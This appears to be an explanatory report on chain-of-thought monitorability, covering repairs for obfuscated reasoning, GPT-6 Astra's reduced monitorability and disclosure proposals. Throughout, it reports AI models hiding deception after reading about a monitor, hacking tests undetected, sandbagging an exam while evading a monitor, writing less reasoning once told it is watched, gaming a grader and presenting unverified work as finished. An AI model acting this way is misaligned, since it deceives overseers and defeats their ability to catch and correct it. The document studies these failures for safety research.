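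Undetected hacks fell from 85% to 17% of outputs mostly because the model hacked less. If the monitor had still detected only 1.4% of hacks, undetected hacks would have fallen to 26%. Better detection accounts for the last 9 or 10 percentage points, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

To find out what the repair had changed, the team had each version of the model write code from its own reasoning and from the other version's. The unrepaired model solved 12.0% of problems from its own reasoning, but 47.6% from the repaired model's. The repaired model solved 48.2% from its own reasoning and only 10.8% from the unrepaired model's. So the unrepaired model could already turn a good plan into correct code. The repair mainly replaced the model's plans with better ones, and barely changed what it did with a given plan.

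### After reading about a monitor

A model can also learn from documents to hide its reasoning, without being rewarded for it. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) demonstrated this in *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation*. They first trained models on invented documents that taught them to conceal product defects from a company's customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more documents of that kind, and another on documents about a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of concealment and about the company shutting down models the monitor catches. None of the documents included examples of reasoning.

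Undetected deception rose in all eight models that read about the monitor. In GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of cases in which the product had a defect. The model often replaced explicit mentions of the defect with general remarks about what it could share with the customer. The effect was weaker when the model had to construct a command for stealing credentials, probably because the model needed its reasoning more for that task.

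This experiment is close to the test that would have shown whether Anwar and colleagues' coding model had an observer model. Two copies learned different things about their observer, and the one that had learned about the monitor wrote reasoning that was harder for the monitor to interpret. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the documents may only have taught the model to avoid certain topics. One reader of Haskins and colleagues suggested that the model was also applying the company's rule against disclosing internal information when it wrote its reasoning, without meaning to deceive anyone.

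*Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduced the damage in GPT-OSS-120B, but not in two other models it tested. It then trained the damaged model for 700 steps with its reward and the χ² penalty. On 107 unfamiliar scenarios with a defect, the share of answers that denied the defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share that disclosed it rose from 17.3% to 74.6%. A monitor that read only the customer's question and the reasoning detected 39.5% of the denials before this training and 93.1% afterwards. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of answers to about 2%.

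Unlike in the coding experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the remaining bad behaviour, which suggests revelation as well as replacement. Detection rose from 38.6% to 92.6% even in scenarios where the model denied a defect at least once both before and after the repair, so the disappearance of hard cases doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The repair was incomplete, however. Before any of this training, the model had disclosed the defect in 98.8% of cases. The denial rate varied between runs, and on average it was lower after 500 steps than after 700. Without the χ² penalty, the model disclosed every defect. The penalty discourages change from the damaged model, so it may have preserved some of the damage.

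### Whether the training teaches evasion

The team wanted a method that would not make a model better at manipulating its reasoning. They acknowledge that this "cannot be guaranteed by a training objective", but argue that training without a monitor's feedback helps, because the model then has no particular monitor to evade.

This is a substantive reply to the worry about dual use, which concerns agents that use an observer model to inform an observer. Here the only "observer" in the reward is the model itself. If the method works as intended, the reasoning becomes readable without the model knowing who is watching, much as a hand reaching for the only bottle on the table is readable. But the method assumes that text which helps the model predict its own output will also help someone else predict it.

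When Anwar and colleagues added their reward to the task with simple equations, they found that this assumption can fail. The smaller model was already rewarded for correct answers and for reasoning that led the monitor to predict a wrong one. Reasoning written in a private code would have earned all three rewards.

In one of five runs, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and showed its work. In three, it partly succeeded at both tasks, sometimes by writing mistakes into its reasoning and then ignoring them in its answer. In the last run, the monitor had instructions to allow for missing steps, and the model wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode. This text scored by far the highest for being informative, although the model got most of its answers wrong. A more capable model might be able to write in such a code without losing accuracy.

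These runs did not include the χ² penalty, which discourages new codes. But the penalty compares the model with its starting point, so it would also discourage the model from dropping a code it had before the repair. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward with the probabilities of a different model, such as the monitor, because unreadable text would not be informative to that model. The model being trained would then again have a particular observer to learn about, and they expect this change to make training harder.

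A model could also learn about the reward itself. Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that its grader rewarded reasoning from which the answer was predictable. The share of texts that contained at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. When they instead described the formula and how to exploit it, the share was 26%. They found explicit attempts to game the grader in only about 1% of texts, and the model's accuracy did not fall. Repeating an answer is fairly harmless, but it shows that the model changed its writing to suit a grader it had been told about.

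*Monitorability Is Trainable* checked one possible warning sign, controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its visible reasoning on request, for example by leaving something out. Haskins and colleagues found that models with more controllable reasoning were better at hiding their deception after reading about the monitor (a correlation of 0.80 across eight models). After adjustment for length, the original GPT-OSS-120B followed 3.2% of instructions about its reasoning, the compressed version 6.1%, and the repaired versions 6.0% and 7.0%. The repair made little difference and did not undo the increase that came with compression. The paper does not report this check for the other two repairs.

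*Learning to Be Monitored* takes the opposite approach and bases rewards on a monitor's judgement. In one of its three training methods, a model reads a prompt that pushes it towards some outcome, such as a deceptive answer. The model gets 4 points if it produces that outcome and its reasoning openly attributes the choice to the prompt. It loses 2 points if the reasoning and the outcome don't match, and gets nothing if neither shows the prompt's influence. A model that deceives openly therefore scores higher than one that ignores the pressure and answers honestly.

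One model's monitorability score rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 with a monitor that was not used in its training. But the experiments did not test whether models trained this way could evade a monitor if they had a reason to. The paper criticises the mutual-information approach because a model can earn that reward by adding information about its output that is irrelevant to the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

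### Beyond deliberately damaged models

Some evidence suggests that the method can also help an undamaged model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training a small DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then having a monitor read part of its reasoning and predict whether the response would be safe. The monitor's score averages its accuracy on safe responses with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so that it would not rise just because unsafe responses became rarer. Guessing would score 50%. With training, the score rose from 64% to 75% on one set, from 68% to 73% on another and from 65% to 70% on the third. Unsafe responses became less common on the first two sets but hardly changed on the third, at about 22%, so the reasoning there became more informative even though the model behaved little better.

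The team also looked for passages that clearly shift the probability of the final answer in reasoning about moral conflicts from Du and colleagues, with a hint in the prompt. The share of texts with at least one such passage rose from 24% to 32%, but the texts more than doubled in length, and the uncertainty range for the increase extended down to zero. The team chose the version after 50 training steps because further training made the reasoning much longer still.

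All of these models are smaller or older than the frontier models whose reasoning developers most need to monitor, and researchers created the worst failures on purpose. Failures that arise on their own may be harder to repair. In one example the team cites from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the model's reasoning identified that it lacked the tools for a coding task and often included the option of disclosing this, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. The reward is meant to discourage this mismatch, but nobody has yet shown that it would do so in a model of that size.

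How long a repair lasts is also unknown. A model that read about the monitor may still know about it afterwards, because the training was not designed to erase that knowledge. Haskins and colleagues found that such models learned to hack without detection about 40% faster when later training penalised suspicious reasoning. They have not tested whether a repaired model would resist the same pressure.

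## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning done without writing it down

Training can make written reasoning more informative only if the model writes some. If a model plans internally, a monitor can judge the plan only from the model's actions. Developers used to have a fairly good argument that models couldn't do this on difficult tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can solve much harder problems without visible reasoning than earlier models could, so the argument now covers fewer tasks.

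### Why hard problems should leave a trace

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer below. Suppose the stack has 100 layers, each layer can do one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that have to happen in order. The model can do the first 100 steps before it has to write a token. That token then goes in at the bottom of the stack, and the next 100 steps can build on it. The model needs ten passes, with at least nine tokens between them. In general, a problem with N sequential steps and a stack of D layers requires at least

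N/D − 1

tokens of intermediate text, rounded up.

The model can also use the internal results of earlier passes, but this doesn't raise the limit. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer can use only what lower layers have produced. Each unwritten step in a chain must therefore happen in a higher layer than the last, so the chain reaches the top layer after at most 100 steps, however long the text is.

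The necessity argument holds that monitoring depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, particularly when it is hard and complex. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers this plausible. It advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer architectures that need written text for long chains of reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal activity as from its written reasoning.

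Nine tokens are only a few words, and the argument doesn't guarantee that they give a full or honest account of 1,000 steps. It also doesn't cover misbehaviour that takes very few steps, such as the minus sign that turned a mathematics answer into a hack. A better-trained model may find a shorter route to the same answer. And the necessary text doesn't have to appear in the visible reasoning, because a model may be able to work through a problem in its commands or its final answer.

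### Counting the unwritten steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It is roughly the length of the longest path through the model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed a version that a company can calculate before it trains a model. They represent the model as a circuit in which each gate combines two numbers into one, and they count the gates along the longest such path. One layer can contribute many gates. For instance, adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 gates in a row, because each round of adding pairs halves how many numbers are left. They limit the circuit to at most 10²⁶ gates, because otherwise an enormous lookup table could replace a long calculation and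 make it look short.

Their main contribution is a rule for what counts as readable. Text counts if it meets three requirements:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand.
- Developers have not added new outputs that lack such a meaning.
- They have not modified the model to treat the text as a code for some other kind of data.

Ordinary training after that doesn't change the depth, even if it makes the reasoning illegible in practice, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to separate today's models from designs for which the necessity argument would fail.

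A looped architecture weakens the argument but doesn't quite defeat it. The model sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. In the example, going through the layers twice per token would cut the minimum from nine tokens to four, and going through them ten times would cut it to zero. If the number of loops is fixed, though, a long enough problem still requires text. A "full-bandwidth transformer" weakens the argument much more, because it passes internal state from each token to the next alongside the text. Over 10,000 tokens, a 100-layer model of this kind could take up to a million consecutive steps without passing through text.

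Media reports have described Astra as a looped transformer, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That allows a little looping, but not a design whose depth grows with the length of the text.

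### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using three kinds of monitor. One saw only the reasoning, another saw only the actions and final answers, and the third saw everything. OpenAI scored the monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of cases of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, however rare misbehaviour is.

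Both the monitor that read only the reasoning and the monitor that saw everything did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It produced more very short or empty reasoning, and what it wrote often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests.

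It remained in two others. In one, about health questions, the prompt included a patient's opinion that shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Du and colleagues found something similar when they hinted at a verdict on moral conflicts. Astra's choice of words also mattered in a set of impossible coding tasks, where it often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate.

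The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, which is only partly reassuring. In some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence of a hint more openly. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when even a monitor with access to everything has become less reliable.

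### Forty minutes of a student's time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested Astra before its release on competition mathematics problems, without letting it write out any reasoning. The result is a time horizon, the time a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI's system card gives the Institute's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result.

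In December the Institute published a wider study of such trends. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, the study found that Astra could solve problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and gives a separate estimate of between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have reached that level about three years early.

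Greater depth may not fully explain the longer horizon. If Pachocki's statement is right, a nearly ninefold jump from one model to the next suggests that Astra also does more with each step. But nobody knows how many sequential steps a 30-minute problem takes, so a modest increase in depth could in principle extend the horizon a good deal.

The Institute found other signs of decline. In its September tests, Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors. People could generally follow the reasoning, but more phrases had no clear meaning. Outsiders often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. In a simulated sandbox, recent models also evaded a monitor of their actions more often than earlier models did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),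 the December report, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

### Where the ability comes from

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how development affects how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor, and different parts of development affected each.

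Unwritten reasoning improved with better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) )

Here p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the n tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture had the same effect.

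Controllability could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The result on pretraining is the hardest for developers to act on. They can avoid looping an architecture or use less model-generated text, but low perplexity is the aim of pretraining, so avoiding its side effect would mean accepting a weaker model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks every frontier company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is largely correlational, and models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways too, so it doesn't establish how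 much of Astra's jump came from pretraining.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's controllability rose. Unlike in previous models, it increased especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the training did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning, since such pressure can lead to obfuscation, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. Architecture could still have helped Astra reason without writing, an effect that Wang and colleagues found for some designs. OpenAI reports that controllability and the ability to reason without writing have risen together, so they may share a cause.

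### Shaping the reasoning on request

When OpenAI first published tests of controllability earlier in 2026, it described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. It measured controllability to get early warning if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was reading it. The test, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares reasoning of similar length. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. The UK Institute's own test gave higher figures, 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra.

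In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official people had called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. A reader would learn nothing from this reasoning about how Astra reached the answer. The question mostly tests memory, though, so Astra may not have needed written steps. According to 凤凰网, the Institute's December study found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

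To mislead a reader with its reasoning, an agent needs an observer model, control over the evidence and a reason. Controllability is the closest available measure of what this requires, but it tests only control. The instruction to leave something out supplies a reason, and the agent doesn't have to work out what the reader would find revealing. An equivalent test for a robot would check whether its arm can follow a detour that someone else has drawn.

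A harder test by OpenAI came closer to combining all three. OpenAI told models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice exam without getting caught, but left them to work out how. A monitor looking for signs of sabotage in the reasoning caught nearly 100% of the sabotaged answers from Sol and fewer than 11% of those from Astra. Astra evidently had at least a rough idea of what the monitor would flag. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

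The necessity argument held up better in another test. OpenAI told models to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming job. It chose problems that Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. OpenAI infers that Astra probably can't hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text. However, the monitor had the advantage of looking specifically for unrelated mathematics.

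If legibility is dual-use, the control that lets Astra obscure its reasoning should also help it make that reasoning clearer. OpenAI tested this on the impossible coding tasks. The monitor caught fewer hacks when Astra was asked to be less monitorable, but no more than usual when it was asked to be more monitorable. Perhaps the monitor already caught most of what it could, or perhaps Astra is better at leaving evidence out than at adding it. The result also suggests that a model could write normally while developers measure its monitorability but reveal less elsewhere.

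### Whether models conceal without being asked

The ability to hide something on request is different from a tendency to hide it. A high controllability score shows that a model can follow an unusual instruction well. The UK Institute limits its finding on omissions to tests with explicit instructions, and has no figures for how often omissions happen in ordinary use.

Incidents outside such tests suggest that the tendency is still weak. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computer systems. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) notes that these agents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs, and considers current systems relatively bad at concealing what they have done. However, the known incidents are a biased sample, because people are less likely to discover those that left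 few traces.

The Institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. OpenAI saw this in Astra when it instructed the model to attack a decoy target. When OpenAI didn't mention a monitor, the one reading Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI then told Astra that something was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. In some attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

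This is the best evidence so far of a frontier model using what it knows about an observer without being told to, but it is limited. OpenAI had ordered the attack, and Astra may have assumed that whoever wanted an attack also wanted it hidden. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor in the exam test without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor's success rate hardly changed. A monitor that could see Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy.

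Researchers will struggle to get better evidence from tests that models recognise as tests. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Rein argues that a record is useful against an adversary only if the adversary can't tamper with it. However strong the tendency is, developers should therefore treat everything an AI system writes as untrusted input, and protect the software that records and displays it as carefully as any other security system.

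### Five conditions and what developers disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly disclose one indicator for each of the five conditions in their chain. The table lists these alongside the findings on Astra.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Findings on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and complex work requires it | Access to the raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Can do much more without it; looped design reported but not confirmed |
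| People can read it | A score for how easily a person can follow it | Compressed, but generally understandable |
| It matches the model's computation | Scores on tests for several kinds of mismatch | Hides the influence of a patient's opinion in some health questions |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes | Very little escapes a monitor that sees everything in one sabotage test; most deliberate underperformance escapes |
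| Reading it improves on watching actions alone | The difference that access to the reasoning makes | Still an improvement on average, but a smaller one than for Sol |

If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Outside access also comes first because nobody can check a developer's figures for the other four indicators without the original reasoning.

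Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each on how informative, verifiable and practical it would be. They then audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. None of the three companies reports all five, but each indicator has been reported by at least one company, so reporting all five appears feasible. Google DeepMind, for instance, has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning is still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

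These disclosures are voluntary, and most of them rest on private tests that nobody outside the company can repeat. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat the audit with deeper access. They don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can use the best methods available and have less opportunity to game a fixed one. But companies using different tests will produce figures that are hard to compare, a problem Davies and Bearman identify in current practice. The UK Institute and OpenAI both measured Astra's controllability in September, and one got 93% and the other 60.9%.

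The proposal doesn't require companies to publish the reasoning itself. The Frontier Model Forum advises against that, because developers might feel pressure to make the reasoning presentable. Competitors could also train their own models on it. Sheffield and colleagues would add opaque serial depth to the list of disclosures. Developers can calculate it in advance, so it could help them decide which model to build, whereas the other figures are mostly available only after the money has been spent.

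Some of this reporting may become less voluntary in Europe. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to the article, the EU's code of practice has developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for a company to let monitorability decline, and will assure each company that its competitors are also making sacrifices to preserve it. Astra is a discouraging first case. OpenAI acknowledged the decline in Astra's monitorability on the day it released the model, and considerable scrutiny followed. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

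### Relying on visible reasoning and preparing to lose it

For now, visible reasoning is worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read it outperform monitors that see only actions, and OpenAI's tests of Astra had the same result. Some misbehaviour is very hard to recognise any other way. A monitor can recognise a destructive command from the action alone, but a model that deliberately does poor research produces much the same work as one that isn't good enough. The tasks that developers most want to entrust to agents also tend to be long, and the necessity argument is strongest for long tasks.

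OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that if monitorability keeps falling at its current rate, the company expects soon to have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says the results on Astra underline the need for ways of checking alignment that don't depend on written reasoning. OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, and on training models to confess. It has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is well aligned.

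None of the alternatives is ready to serve as a replacement. *Loss of Oversight*, the UK Institute's May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. In a summary of the report, Taylor says that some developers already use simple detectors of internal activity, but that the more advanced methods are too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

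A company that announces it is moving on from readable reasoning could also weaken its own reasons to preserve it in the meantime. Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI systems that cannot be monitored. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. Following this principle would mean giving up some advances, such as a looped design that made a model more capable but harder to read.

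### What the experts disagree about

The May report lists more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate and concludes that it probably will without intervention. Taylor personally thinks developers can currently catch most AI systems that deliberately do something bad, but that they may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in internal states will replace those that reason in text. Such a change could defeat the necessity argument all at once, whereas better pretraining only reduces the range of tasks the argument covers. Companies have a commercial reason to make the change, since internal states can carry far more information than words. However, Sheffield and colleagues found that opaque serial depth has grown only slowly in recent years among models with public weights, though this is weak evidence about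 unreleased designs.

They also disagreed about how far models will come to think in concepts that people don't have. If they do, their reasoning could be written in plain English and still not convey what they mean. A third disagreement was about honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, such as OpenAI's decoy target. A model that resists one may be well behaved or may have recognised the trap.

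The last disagreement is about training models to be more open. Many experts thought such training could become a central part of oversight as the need for written reasoning declines. But the openness might not carry over to real use, because a model could learn to appear open only where training rewards it. *Loss of Oversight* also recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that these can serve as an independent check. A developer who trains visible reasoning to be informative gives up some of that independence, even if the reward doesn't depend on any monitor's verdict.

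The report also recommends that risk assessments include forecasts of whether the properties they depend on will last, so that someone notices if a safety argument stops being valid. Astra shows how difficult this forecasting will be. A developer relying on the forecast from April's data would have expected no model to do seven minutes' work without writing it down until about 2028, but in September OpenAI released one that could probably do far more.
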